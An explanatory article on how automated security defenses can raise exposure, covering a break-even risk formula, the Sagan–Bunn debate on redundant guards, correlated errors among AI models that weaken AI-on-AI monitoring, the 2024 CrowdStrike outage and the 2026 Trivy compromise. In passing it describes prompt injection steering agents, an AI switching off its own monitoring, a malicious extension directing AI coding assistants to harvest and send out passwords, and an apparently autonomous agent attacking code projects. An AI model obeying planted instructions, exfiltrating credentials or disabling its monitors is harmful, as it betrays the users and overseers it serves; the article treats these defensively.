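# When automated defenses against AI threats increase exposure to them

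## How a safeguard can add risk

Defensive automation is software that watches, restricts or responds to threats with little or no human action at the time. Spam filters and virus scanners are old examples. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to read alerts, identify malicious programs and disconnect suspect machines from the network within seconds. These systems often make organizations safer, but a system can add more danger than it removes if it breaks, an attacker takes it over, or the people around it stop paying attention because they rely on it.

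The software does three jobs, and many products combine them. Monitoring systems collect telemetry (the logs, measurements and alerts that a running system produces about itself) and search it for signs of trouble. Access controls set privileges, which determine what a program or account may read, change or run. One such control is a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting the rest of the machine or network. Response systems quarantine a file, lock an account or install a fix when something looks wrong.

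The threats differ in who the adversary is. The most familiar adversary is a human attacker who uses AI to find flaws or write deceptive messages faster. An outsider may also hijack the victim's own AI system. This matters most for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions, such as running commands, as well as produce text. Attackers can steer an agent by prompt injection, in which they plant text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. An AI system might also act against its operators without an outsider's involvement, for instance by switching off its monitoring software. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted guidance with separate parts on securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting attackers who use it. The part on defending with AI also mentions risks from building AI into detection and response, according to SiliconANGLE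 (2025).

A defense can add risk through the access, input and updates it needs to work. A monitoring program often has to read every file on a machine, so it runs with high privileges. It also has to handle hostile material, such as suspicious attachments and logs that an intruder may have written. Both enlarge the attack surface, the points where an attacker can send input to a system or gain access to it. A flaw in the part that opens attachments can allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run chosen programs on someone else's machine, in this case with the monitoring program's privileges. Defenses also need frequent updates to keep up with new threats, and every update channel is an opening for supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches its victims through software or updates they already trust.

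### The break-even point

Exposure is the expected harm from all the ways a system can fail or be taken over, including those its defenses add. A defense is worth having only if it prevents more expected harm than it adds.

Suppose an organization faces a serious compromise with yearly probability *p*. It installs a defense that stops a share *r* of such events, so the old danger shrinks to (1 − *r*)*p*. The defense also opens a route of its own, and a compromise comes through that route with yearly probability *q*. If the two routes are independent, the chance of at least one compromise in the year is

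(1 − *r*)*p* + *q* − (1 − *r*)*pq*

This is larger than the original *p* whenever

*q* > *rp* / (1 − (1 − *r*)*p*)

If *p* = 10% and *r* = 50%, the limit is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. A defense that halves the danger still increases overall risk if its own yearly chance of causing a compromise is above that limit.

That allowance treats every compromise as equally bad. Security software often runs on every machine an organization owns, with permission to change almost anything, so an intruder who controls it may do far more damage than one who has fooled a single employee. If a compromise through the defense does ten times the damage, it cancels ten times as much of the benefit, and the limit falls to about 0.5%.

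The limit also depends on the initial risk. An organization with a yearly risk of 1% instead of 10% can tolerate a *q* of only about 0.5% from a defense that halves its risk, or 0.05% if the damage is tenfold. A product that suits a bank under constant attack can therefore be a mistake for a small firm that nobody has much reason to attack. Each added layer of defense also has a lower limit, because the earlier layers leave less risk to remove. If one sound defense has cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the limit is 2.6% for a second that halves the remainder and 1.3% for a third. The risks that the products add also accumulate. Ten products, each with a 1% yearly chance of letting someone in, together have a chance of nearly 10%.

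Human behavior affects *r*. Automation complacency occurs when the people who supervise an automated system check it less. Automation bias occurs when people follow a machine's output, or miss what it failed to flag, despite contrary evidence. Suppose staff trust the new defense and grow careless, raising the danger before any blocking from 10% to 12%. The defense still stops half, but 6% remains instead of 5%. It therefore reduces the original danger by only 40%, and the limit on *q* drops to about 4.3%.

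None of these inputs is easy to measure. Organizations can estimate *r* by testing a product against known attacks, though attackers adapt. They may have no data on *q* until something goes wrong. The formula is still useful because it shows which quantities people need to consider when arguing for or against a defense.

### Why more guards may mean less security

In 2004 Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, used the example of guards at nuclear sites to argue that added protection can backfire. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials had rushed to deploy more guards at US nuclear facilities, and experts had urged Congress to add still more. Sagan's paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, describes three ways extra guards can make a site less secure.

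Adding extra safeguards relies on what engineers call redundancy, which means duplicating a critical part so that the system survives if one copy fails. If pumps fail independently, each one time in ten, then two fail together one time in a hundred and three fail together one time in a thousand. But suppose there is also a 2% chance of a flood that would disable every pump. The chance of losing all three is then about 2.1%, twenty-one times the earlier figure, and adding more pumps hardly changes it. This is called common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards, or many users of the same safeguard, at once.

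Sagan's first mechanism is that an extra component can itself cause the whole system to fail. Ghaffarzadegan repeats the example of aircraft engines in *How a System Backfires*. Each added engine makes it less likely that all of them will fail, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring down the plane.

For guards, the equivalent of the engine fire is an insider, a guard who works for the attackers. If each guard has an independent probability *s* of being one, the chance of at least one insider among *n* guards is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If *s* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is 4.9% with five guards, 18% with twenty and 63% with a hundred. If hasty hiring weakens background checks and raises *s* to 2%, the chance with twenty guards rises to 33%.

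Guards can themselves be insider threats. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. It also describes the 1984 murder of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. Officials had added security personnel after threats against her life, and one of the new guards was among the two who shot her.

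A backup can cause trouble even when nobody involved is a traitor. Geoff Forden's blog post *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) recounts a Cold War case from one of Sagan's earlier books. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling over its warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a communications line had failed. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the radar. If it had hit the radar, both would have gone silent together, and commanders might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun.

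Sagan's second mechanism is shirking. People who know that others are checking the same thing tend to check less. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers contributed, which is plausible but hard to prove from one crash. Bunn and Sagan's guide gives a better-documented case. Before a US Army major shot dead thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, FBI-led task forces in San Diego and Washington each wrongly believed that the other was monitoring his emails to a suspected terrorist.

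In the third mechanism, overcompensation, the people in charge feel safer and so take on more risk. Norman describes operators who run a machine past its first limit because they expect a second detector to catch any problem. The parallel in computing would be a manager who gives an AI agent wider access because it is monitored. Norman adds a mechanism that Sagan did not list, in which conscientious employees defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work. They prop open locked doors or write down passwords that they have to change too often.

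### How far the argument goes

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied to Sagan in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that guards do not behave like independent machine parts, and gave further reasons why adding them might improve security less than expected, such as exhaustion among staff on longer shifts. But he objected that there was no public data on how strong any of these effects were, and that the conclusion depends almost entirely on their strength.

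Bunn showed this by changing the numbers in Sagan's example of shirking. Sagan assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard, then tried 0.95. In the last variant, a lone guard is only 10% effective, and each guard's effectiveness rises as the force grows to ten, then slowly declines. The table gives the results, counting the force as successful if at least one guard succeeds.

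| Effect of each added guard on every guard | 1 guard | 2 guards | 5 guards | 9 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 56% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 92% | 87% |
| Multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |
| Multiply by 1.2 up to ten guards, then by 0.95 | 10% | 23% | 69% | 99% |

The best force is two guards under Sagan's assumption, but stopping at two would be a disaster under the last assumption. Bunn thought the subtractive version implausible because many sites employ large guard forces, so experienced people evidently don't believe the extra guards are useless. This is fairly weak evidence, since Sagan was warning those same people. Bunn left the right question open: "is there an elbow in the curve, and are we there yet?"

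Bunn also gave reasons why a larger force might do better than its size alone would suggest. Guards are more likely to stay and fight if they expect to win. More staff makes it possible to require two people for every critical task, so that no insider acts alone. A larger force is also weakened less when a guard changes sides. Against three attackers, one defection would put a force of five in serious trouble but would hardly matter to a force of twenty. So the rising chance of at least one insider, in the calculation above, does not by itself show that security falls. The effect also depends on how much harm one insider can do, and one who can open the vault alone is more dangerous than one who can only fire a rifle.

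Two-person rules also have a weakness, as Bunn and Sagan acknowledged in their guide. In 2004, thieves robbed the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland of £26 million by kidnapping the families of the two managers who were both needed to open its vault.

Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation in which officials keep hiring guards until the public feels safe. Only the insider mechanism was enough by itself to make security fall as guards were added. Shirking wasted money and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause this reversal by itself, but it kept the system close to the point where an insider could cause it. When supervision grew along with the guard force, the reversal disappeared.

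These results depend a good deal on how Ghaffarzadegan set up the model. A guard's effectiveness never drops below 55%, however many colleagues there are, so enough hiring always overcomes shirking. But the likelihood of infiltration rises twentyfold once there are a fifth more guards than the available supervision can cover. The simulation is evidence about which assumptions matter, chiefly the one about supervision, but it provides little evidence about real guards.

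According to Ghaffarzadegan, one of the other critics thought Sagan had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy, and another doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, since a single guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. In CISAC's 2017 panel discussion *Insider Threats*, Sagan said the exchange with Bunn had made both of them realize how little good empirical work on insiders existed. In the guide they wrote together, Sagan and Bunn warn managers not to assume that more guards automatically bring more security, but they also recommend several layers of protection because any single one can fail. Sagan's argument is a reason to examine each added safeguard, but it does not support the view that fewer are better.

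### Shared causes in software

Of the three mechanisms, common-mode failure applies most directly to computers, and nuclear engineers have studied it for half a century. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014) defines it as the failure of two or more items in the same manner because of a single event or cause. The IEC, an international standards body, defines the broader term "common cause failures" as failures, from a single cause, of items that one would otherwise consider independent. It adds that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. Here, "common-mode failure" refers to both.

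*Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a running dispute with plant operators over whether failures had a shared cause. After one component failed, operators would argue that the failure was a one-off because the backup had passed a test or because the two parts differed slightly. The regulator does not accept either as proof, because the shared cause is often organizational, such as a poor maintenance process, and could have damaged the backup just as easily. Two security products from different companies can also look independent while relying on the same cloud provider, widely used code library or administrator's password.

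Safeguards often add risk by making a system more complex. *Common-mode/common cause failure*, a review in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, traces potential common-mode failures to complexity added to system designs and calls these failures "the product of a supersafe philosophy."

Shared causes are also a bigger problem for software than for guards, because every copy of a program has the same flaws, whereas one traitor among a hundred guards still leaves ninety-nine others. Suppose that 1,000 companies each face a 1% yearly chance that their security software fails badly. If they all use different products with unrelated flaws, about ten companies suffer in an average year, and the other 990 can help or cover for them. If they all use one product and a single flaw accounts for the risk, nothing happens in ninety-nine years out of a hundred, and in the remaining year all 1,000 fail on the same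 day. The average is still ten failures a year, and each company's own risk is still 1%, so a company's break-even calculation doesn't reflect the difference.

AI may introduce a shared cause of failure that is harder to see. An organization that does not fully trust one model can have a second model check it, but this helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even across companies and designs, which makes an independent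 check harder to get. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

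These studies used multiple-choice questions and forecasts, which are very different from security work, and their models are no longer the newest. Their results therefore can't show how often two AI monitors would miss the same attack, but they are still a reason to test whether monitors make independent mistakes before relying on that independence. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem in security work because attackers look for them.

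### A wider list of harms

Sagan's mechanisms leave out some ways a security measure can go wrong, including by harming outsiders. Chua, Parkin and colleagues (2019) compiled a broader list in *Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures*. They considered what might go wrong with the usual remedies for five kinds of online abuse and fraud, and sorted the possible harms into seven types.

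| Harm | What happens | An example from Chua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The harm moves elsewhere | Phishing sites move to hosts that resist takedown |
| Insecure norms | People pick up unsafe habits | Users rely on technical controls |
| Additional costs | Someone has to do extra work | Staff review abuse reports by hand |
| Misuse | People turn the measure to harmful ends | Users file false reports over personal grievances |
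| Misclassification | The system treats the innocent as guilty | Strict identity checks shut out people without documents |
| Amplification | The measure increases what it was meant to prevent | An attempt to remove content draws attention to it |
| Disruption | One measure interferes with another | Removing abusive posts destroys evidence |

Each type comes with a question to ask before deploying a measure, such as how the measure could be used in attacks. Chua and colleagues do not weight the harms. They leave the user to judge how likely and how serious each one is, and they accept that the benefit may justify some harm. In the break-even calculation, misuse raises *q* and insecure norms lower *r*. Displacement does not appear in the calculation because the harm falls on someone else, so a defense can benefit its buyer without making the world any safer.

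Misuse is the most common harm from defensive automation. In 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a scanner that programmers run to find security flaws in software. Attackers have also hijacked AI agents through the code the agents were checking, and intruders have exploited the interception systems built into telephone networks. Attackers can also forge logs so that an AI agent misclassifies a harmless target as a threat and acts against it. Insecure norms develop when people approve automated decisions without really checking them. Faulty bug reports written by AI create extra work for the software maintainers who have to sort through them. Shutting down networks to stop a runaway AI, as some have proposed, could disrupt the work of defenders, who need those networks too.

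A security program can crash the machines it protects, even without an attacker, if its maker sends out a bad update. This is one of the simplest failures, but it doesn't fit obviously into the table.

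## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on Friday, July 19, 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, to collect telemetry on possible new attack techniques. The file made Windows crash, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after release, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A day later, Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

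Falcon is endpoint protection software. It runs a program called a sensor on each of an organization's laptops and servers to detect and block malicious behavior. The sensor includes machine-learning models, but the faulty file contained detection rules that CrowdStrike's engineers had written. The outage therefore provides evidence about the risks of deep access and fast updates, which AI-based defenses also need, but little evidence about errors made by AI.

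### Why security software runs in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and manages memory, files and hardware for other programs. Ordinary programs run outside it, in user mode, where a crash normally ends only the program that crashed. Falcon runs partly inside the kernel, through a component called a driver.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains what security companies gain from running drivers in the kernel. A driver can see programs start and files change anywhere on the machine, and can block them. It can load early in startup, before malicious software that also tries to load early. It is hard to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights. Some heavy work, such as analyzing network traffic, may also run faster in the kernel. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* of kernel access adds that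 some ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, can write to disk in a way that looks like the system's own memory management, and that a user-mode program has almost no practical way to intercept those writes.

A mistake in kernel code can stop the whole machine, because the kernel cannot fail and restart as an application can. Microsoft therefore describes running security software in the kernel as trading resilience for visibility and resistance to tampering. Microsoft has moved some of its own code out of the kernel, including the part that reads font files.

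### Two routes for updates

One of the two ways CrowdStrike updated Falcon was by releasing new versions of the sensor, which contained program code and AI models. The company tested each version at length, ran it on its own machines and gave it to early adopters before offering it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The other route, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, carried only data, such as patterns of behavior for the sensor to look for. These files skipped the gradual rollout, and the setting that kept a customer one or two versions behind did not apply to them. Customers who stayed on an older sensor version still received the July file if that version was 7.11 or later.

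CrowdStrike used the fast route because attackers keep changing their methods. Building, testing and certifying new kernel code takes time, and an attack seen at one customer might reach others before the next sensor version is ready. Sending data also seemed safer than sending code, because the driver stayed the same. But Microsoft's certification program tests each sensor release with the content files current at that time, so no certificate could cover a file written afterwards.

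### How the file got through

The fault began in February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for detecting the misuse of named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to pass data to one another. A template lists the fields that a detection rule can use. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file that defined this template listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

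The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule built on the template had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to use the missing 21st value. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific match in field 21. The sensor's interpreter, which applies the rules, looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. The number it found there did not point to valid memory, and Windows crashed when the interpreter tried to read from that address.

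CrowdStrike had several opportunities to catch the mismatch.

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | The build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of values |
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases used a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test on March 5 | The test rule accepted any value |
| Four rules released in March and April | They also used wildcards in field 21 |
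| Validator that checked the new rules in July | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
| Interpreter on the customer's machine | It did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list |

These checks were much less independent than they look. The tests and the four earlier rules all avoided field 21, so their success gave no information about what would happen when a rule used it. The validator compared new rules with the definitions file, which was the source of the wrong number. CrowdStrike nevertheless cited the stress test, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases as its reasons for sending out the July rules. This was a common-mode failure, in which one wrong assumption about field 21 defeated several safeguards.

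A staged release would have limited the damage even if nobody had understood the bug. In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small group of machines and watches for trouble before sending it to larger groups. CrowdStrike did this for new sensor versions but not for these rules. If it had stopped after sending the file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

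### Ten days of repairs

Restarting often did not help, because the sensor stores its content files on disk and its driver loads early in startup, so a machine could crash again before it could download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave manual steps for machines that could not stay online long enough. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* recounts that, in the crash reports some owners share with Microsoft, this driver went from no crashes the day before to more than 4 million on over 2 million machines, or about two per machine.

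Technicians had to remove the file by hand from many computers, and disk encryption made this harder because they might need a recovery key to get in. BornCity's *Microsoft's analysis of the CrowdStrike incident and recommendations* mentions both problems. Encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop, but here it hindered the repair of another defense. Chua and colleagues call this type of harm disruption. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to help (Microsoft, 2024). By the afternoon of July 29, US Pacific time, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

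PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* lists 3,000 canceled flights, 11,800 delayed flights, canceled surgeries and disrupted emergency call centers. The financial cost is less certain. Channel Insider reports that the affected organizations lost an estimated $5.4 billion combined but does not name who made the estimate. That is about $635 per affected machine, which is plausible for an office computer out of action for a day or more but doesn't verify how the total was calculated.

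Within days of the outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) wrote to CrowdStrike that malicious actors had already tried to take advantage of it, presumably targeting the company's Latin American customers. The flaw itself does not seem to have given attackers access to systems. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that the bug did not allow remote code execution or let an attacker gain extra privileges. This is the company's judgment of its own product, though it says others reviewed the analysis. The July failure therefore adds little to the chance of a compromise in the break-even calculation, but it counts toward exposure because the defense did the damage directly.

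### One product, a thousand customers

In the earlier example of 1,000 companies with a 1% yearly risk each, sharing a product left the average at ten failures a year but made all the companies fail at once. With separate products and unrelated flaws, about 4 to 16 companies usually fail in a year, and the chance of more than 20 failing is about 0.15%.

Now suppose the shared product is half as likely to fail as the separate ones, with a yearly risk of 0.5%. Each company has made a sensible choice in using it, and the average falls to five failures a year, but the worst case is still 1,000.

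The better product can even increase average downtime, because companies that fail together have to wait for the same technicians. Suppose the technicians can restore 50 companies a day. When failures are independent, the technicians normally restore each failed company within a day, and downtime totals about ten company-days a year. When all 1,000 companies fail at once, the last group waits twenty days, and downtime totals 10,500 company-days.

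| | Separate products, 1% risk | Shared product, 1% risk | Shared product, 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a year | Practically zero | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average downtime per year | About 10 company-days | 105 company-days | 52.5 company-days |

The shared product has half the risk but causes five times as much downtime on average. The repair rate is invented, and a higher one would shrink the difference. With enough crews to restore all 1,000 companies in a day, the shared product would cause less downtime on average, though it would still have the same worst case.

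Real products fall between these extremes. The July file did not affect machines that were switched off during the 78 minutes, or any Mac or Linux machine. But the overlap within large organizations was considerable. The research firm ETR contacted 100 customers on the day of the outage and found that 96 were affected, according to SiliconANGLE. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with enterprises that run critical services. A count of machines understates the shared risk if the product is concentrated in airlines and hospitals.

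Sharing a vendor can also improve security, because a company that monitors many customers can learn from an attack on one and send protection to the others. This may be why its product has a lower average risk. Splitting the same customers among ten companies would make the worst case smaller but might leave each customer with a weaker defense.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike fixed the bug within weeks. It made the sensor supply all 21 values, added a check to stop the interpreter from reading past the end of the list, and required tests with specific values in every field. It also began releasing content updates in stages, with a waiting period after each one, and gave customers some control over when and where the updates arrive. The company hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

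Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, confirmed the gradual releases in testimony to Congress that September, SecurityWeek reported. Later changes were meant to help machines recover. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* describes sensors that detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to a safe mode. Customers can also keep their content at a chosen version, according to VentureBeat's *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*.

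Microsoft turned some of these practices into rules for other companies. Since April 2025, antivirus makers have had to meet new requirements to keep the right to have their Windows drivers signed. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that they must release security updates gradually, through rings, and monitor the results. In August 2025, Microsoft also introduced Quick Machine Recovery. When a widespread fault prevents computers from starting, they enter a separate recovery system, where Microsoft can send them a repair. This addresses the worst feature of the July outage, but it is on by default only in home editions of Windows. An administrator has to enable it in the professional and enterprise editions. Quick Machine Recovery also adds another update channel that has to be protected.

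The larger project is to move security software out of the kernel. Under the Windows endpoint security platform, Microsoft's code in Windows reports events to security products, which run in user mode and can block activity they classify as malicious. If such a product crashes, Windows should keep running. Microsoft began a private preview in mid-2025 and made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026.

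Products that use the platform are only starting to arrive. In Microsoft's *What's next*, Bitdefender and Sophos each list one for the last quarter of 2026. CrowdStrike lists Falcon for the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft also plans a preview version of Defender. Most of the other vendors give dates in the first half of 2027. Not all of these products will leave the kernel. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, and in *Preparing for what's next* (2025), Microsoft promises to keep supporting other companies' kernel drivers. In late 2026, most customers therefore still depend on the older design, with better testing and slower releases.

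Some engineers have doubted whether the new platform can do everything a driver does. In an article listed on Elastic's *Endpoint Protection & Security* page, Pavel Yosifovich examined a preview version and found that it could notify a security product that a program was starting but seemed to offer no way to block it. Microsoft says that products can block events in the released version. CrowdStrike objects more broadly that user-mode software is easier to tamper with and that some user-mode bugs can also crash a machine. When a user-mode product stops working, the computer keeps running without full protection. A hospital might accept an hour of reduced protection to keep its records available, but a bank might be safer switching off its payment server.

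Soon after the outage, Microsoft recommended a middle course in which a company keeps a small driver in the kernel to collect data and block threats, and does everything else in user mode, including reading new content files. The July file crashed Windows because Falcon interpreted it inside the kernel. With this design, the same bug would probably have crashed only part of Falcon.

### When a delay is dangerous

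Staging an update also carries a risk, because attackers may reach machines in the later rings before the update does. The danger is greatest with fixes for software flaws. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack machines that still run the old one. Joe Desimone at Elastic used language models to study a Windows fix this way and produced a reliable exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. His work doesn't establish how many hours a criminal group would need to do the same.

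The July file was much less urgent. It gathered telemetry on techniques that might be new, and CrowdStrike had not released a rule based on that template since April. A delay of a few hours would probably have done customers very little harm.

Other updates matter more, and a rough calculation can compare the harm from delaying them with the harm from an outage. After the outage, CrowdStrike still released 10 to 12 content updates a day, or about 4,000 a year, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). Suppose staging delays each update by six hours, and one update in a hundred concerns an attack already under way that compromises one unprotected machine in a million every hour. Across 8.5 million machines, the delay allows about 51 compromises per urgent update, or some 2,000 a year. If staging also prevents one outage like July's every ten years,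 it avoids an average of 850,000 crashes a year. Staging would do more harm than good only if a compromise were more than 400 times as harmful as a crash.

That is possible, since one compromised machine can give an intruder access to a whole network, but it is a high threshold. The threshold falls quickly if attacks speed up. If the attack reached one machine in ten thousand every hour, a compromise would need to be only about four times as costly as a crash, and six hours would be much too long to wait.

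An urgent rule can run on a small ring of machines for several minutes before wider release, and a routine one for hours. Several minutes might have been enough in July, because the sensor crashed Windows the next time it received a notice of pipe activity. Neither delay would catch a fault that took days to appear. Rings can also limit the spread of a malicious update, but only if the attacker has not taken over the system that controls the release.

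## The compromise of the Trivy security scanner in 2026

In March 2026, attackers took over the system that releases Trivy, a free program that searches other software for security flaws. They used the system to distribute versions that stole passwords and keys from the organizations running them. Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, which was an accident that visibly crashed machines, the attack left Trivy scanning as usual, so its users saw the results they expected.

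### A scanner next to the keys

Most software companies publish through a build pipeline, an automated series of steps that compiles, tests and releases code, often many times a day. One of those steps is a vulnerability scanner, which lists a program's components, looks them up in a database of known flaws, and can halt the release if it finds a serious one. Trivy also checks the files that configure cloud servers, and it is built into GitLab and other widely used products, according to *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (Robert, 2026). More than 10,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, use Trivy's add-on, according to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026).

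The pipeline also holds the credentials its last steps need, including one key for uploading the finished package and another for changing the company's cloud servers. The scanner doesn't need either key to read code, but many pipelines run every step on the same machine and store the credentials where any program on it can find them. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that one common way of running Trivy even gives it effectively complete control of the host machine.

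### The February theft

Anyone can propose a change to Trivy's code on GitHub. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, had an automated workflow that checked each proposal for its effects on other programs. The workflow ran with Aqua's privileges even when the proposal came from a stranger, and by mistake it ran a file from the proposal. A stranger could therefore run code with access to Aqua's secrets. The workflow dated from October 2025. The security firm BoostSecurity flagged it with an automated scanner that November, but Aqua removed it only after the attack.

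The thief wanted a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) traces the theft to a throwaway account that submitted a proposal just after midnight UTC on February 27 and most likely had the token about ten minutes later. About five hours later, an account called hackerbot-claw, whose profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent," began attacking other projects. It attacked Trivy the next day. Trivy's maintainers think the same attacker controlled both accounts.

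At least 33 of Aqua's workflows used the stolen token, and it probably let the attacker change most of the company's open-source projects. The attacker deleted years of Trivy releases and replaced the project with an empty one, which broke pipelines that downloaded Trivy from GitHub. The attacker also published a malicious version of Trivy's code editor extension, which tried to make any AI coding assistants on a programmer's machine collect passwords and send them out.

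It is uncertain how much of this an AI did. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, accepted the account's description of itself as an autonomous bot. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, also described the campaign as autonomous. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper (2026), three engineers at Datadog, one of the targets, did the same in *When an AI agent came knocking*. They called hackerbot-claw an AI agent, although in one caption they wrote only that the attacker "claimed to be an AI agent."

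*Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) examines the evidence most closely. The account once uploaded an attack 11 seconds after copying a project, too fast for someone to have typed it, although a person could have prepared the files beforehand. Other signs pointed to a person. Someone started 10 of the 69 runs of the account's own automation by hand, and activity clustered at two times of day. Cohen concluded that a human chose the targets and made the main decisions while a language model wrote and submitted the attacks. That is plausible, but the script that probably took the token was built on a publicly available tool and needed no AI. Neither Aqua nor GitHub reports any sign of AI in the March attack.

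### Replacing stolen credentials

Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials. Aqua Security acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the replacement was incomplete. The attacker kept some access through credentials that still worked.

The maintainers' advisory on GitHub, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), describes one way this could have happened. Aqua cancelled the old credentials over a few days rather than all at once. Anyone who still held a working token during those days could have used it to read the new secrets as Aqua issued them.

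This explanation is only a possibility. Proulx first reported that Aqua had never replaced the main token, but corrected this after another researcher noticed that a scheduled job using the token had failed six times in a row from February 28, which would happen if the old token had stopped working. On March 20, Proulx still considered how the attacker had regained access an open question.

Docker advises companies to revoke every credential before issuing new ones. This closes the gap but stops all automated work until the replacements are in place, which is most disruptive when dozens of workflows depend on one token. It also requires a complete list of what to revoke. On March 22, three days after the malicious releases, the attacker returned, uploaded two more malicious versions using a separate set of stolen Docker credentials, and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

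### The malicious releases and their spread

At about 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attacker used an Aqua service account to start the release of a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. At the same time, the attacker tampered with two add-ons that run or install Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Pipelines use version labels, called tags, to select which add-on code to fetch. By Aqua Security's count, the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 tags on the first add-on and all 7 on the second to malicious code. Other analyses give 75 of 76 for the first. Even users who had chosen a version years earlier and never upgraded received the malicious code the next time their pipeline ran.

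The altered script first searched the machine's memory and more than 50 file locations for passwords and keys and sent what it found to the attacker. It then ran the real scan.

One of the pipelines using Trivy belonged to LiteLLM, a software library that lets programs send requests to many AI models. On March 24, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. These versions also stole credentials. They stayed up for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Many AI tools include LiteLLM, so a programmer could have installed it without asking for it.

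In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say they believe the compromised Trivy took the company's publishing keys during a security scan. They give three reasons it could: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, the publishing keys were permanent and visible to every step, and the pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying an exact version. They have since begun moving the security scans into an environment separate from the publishing step.

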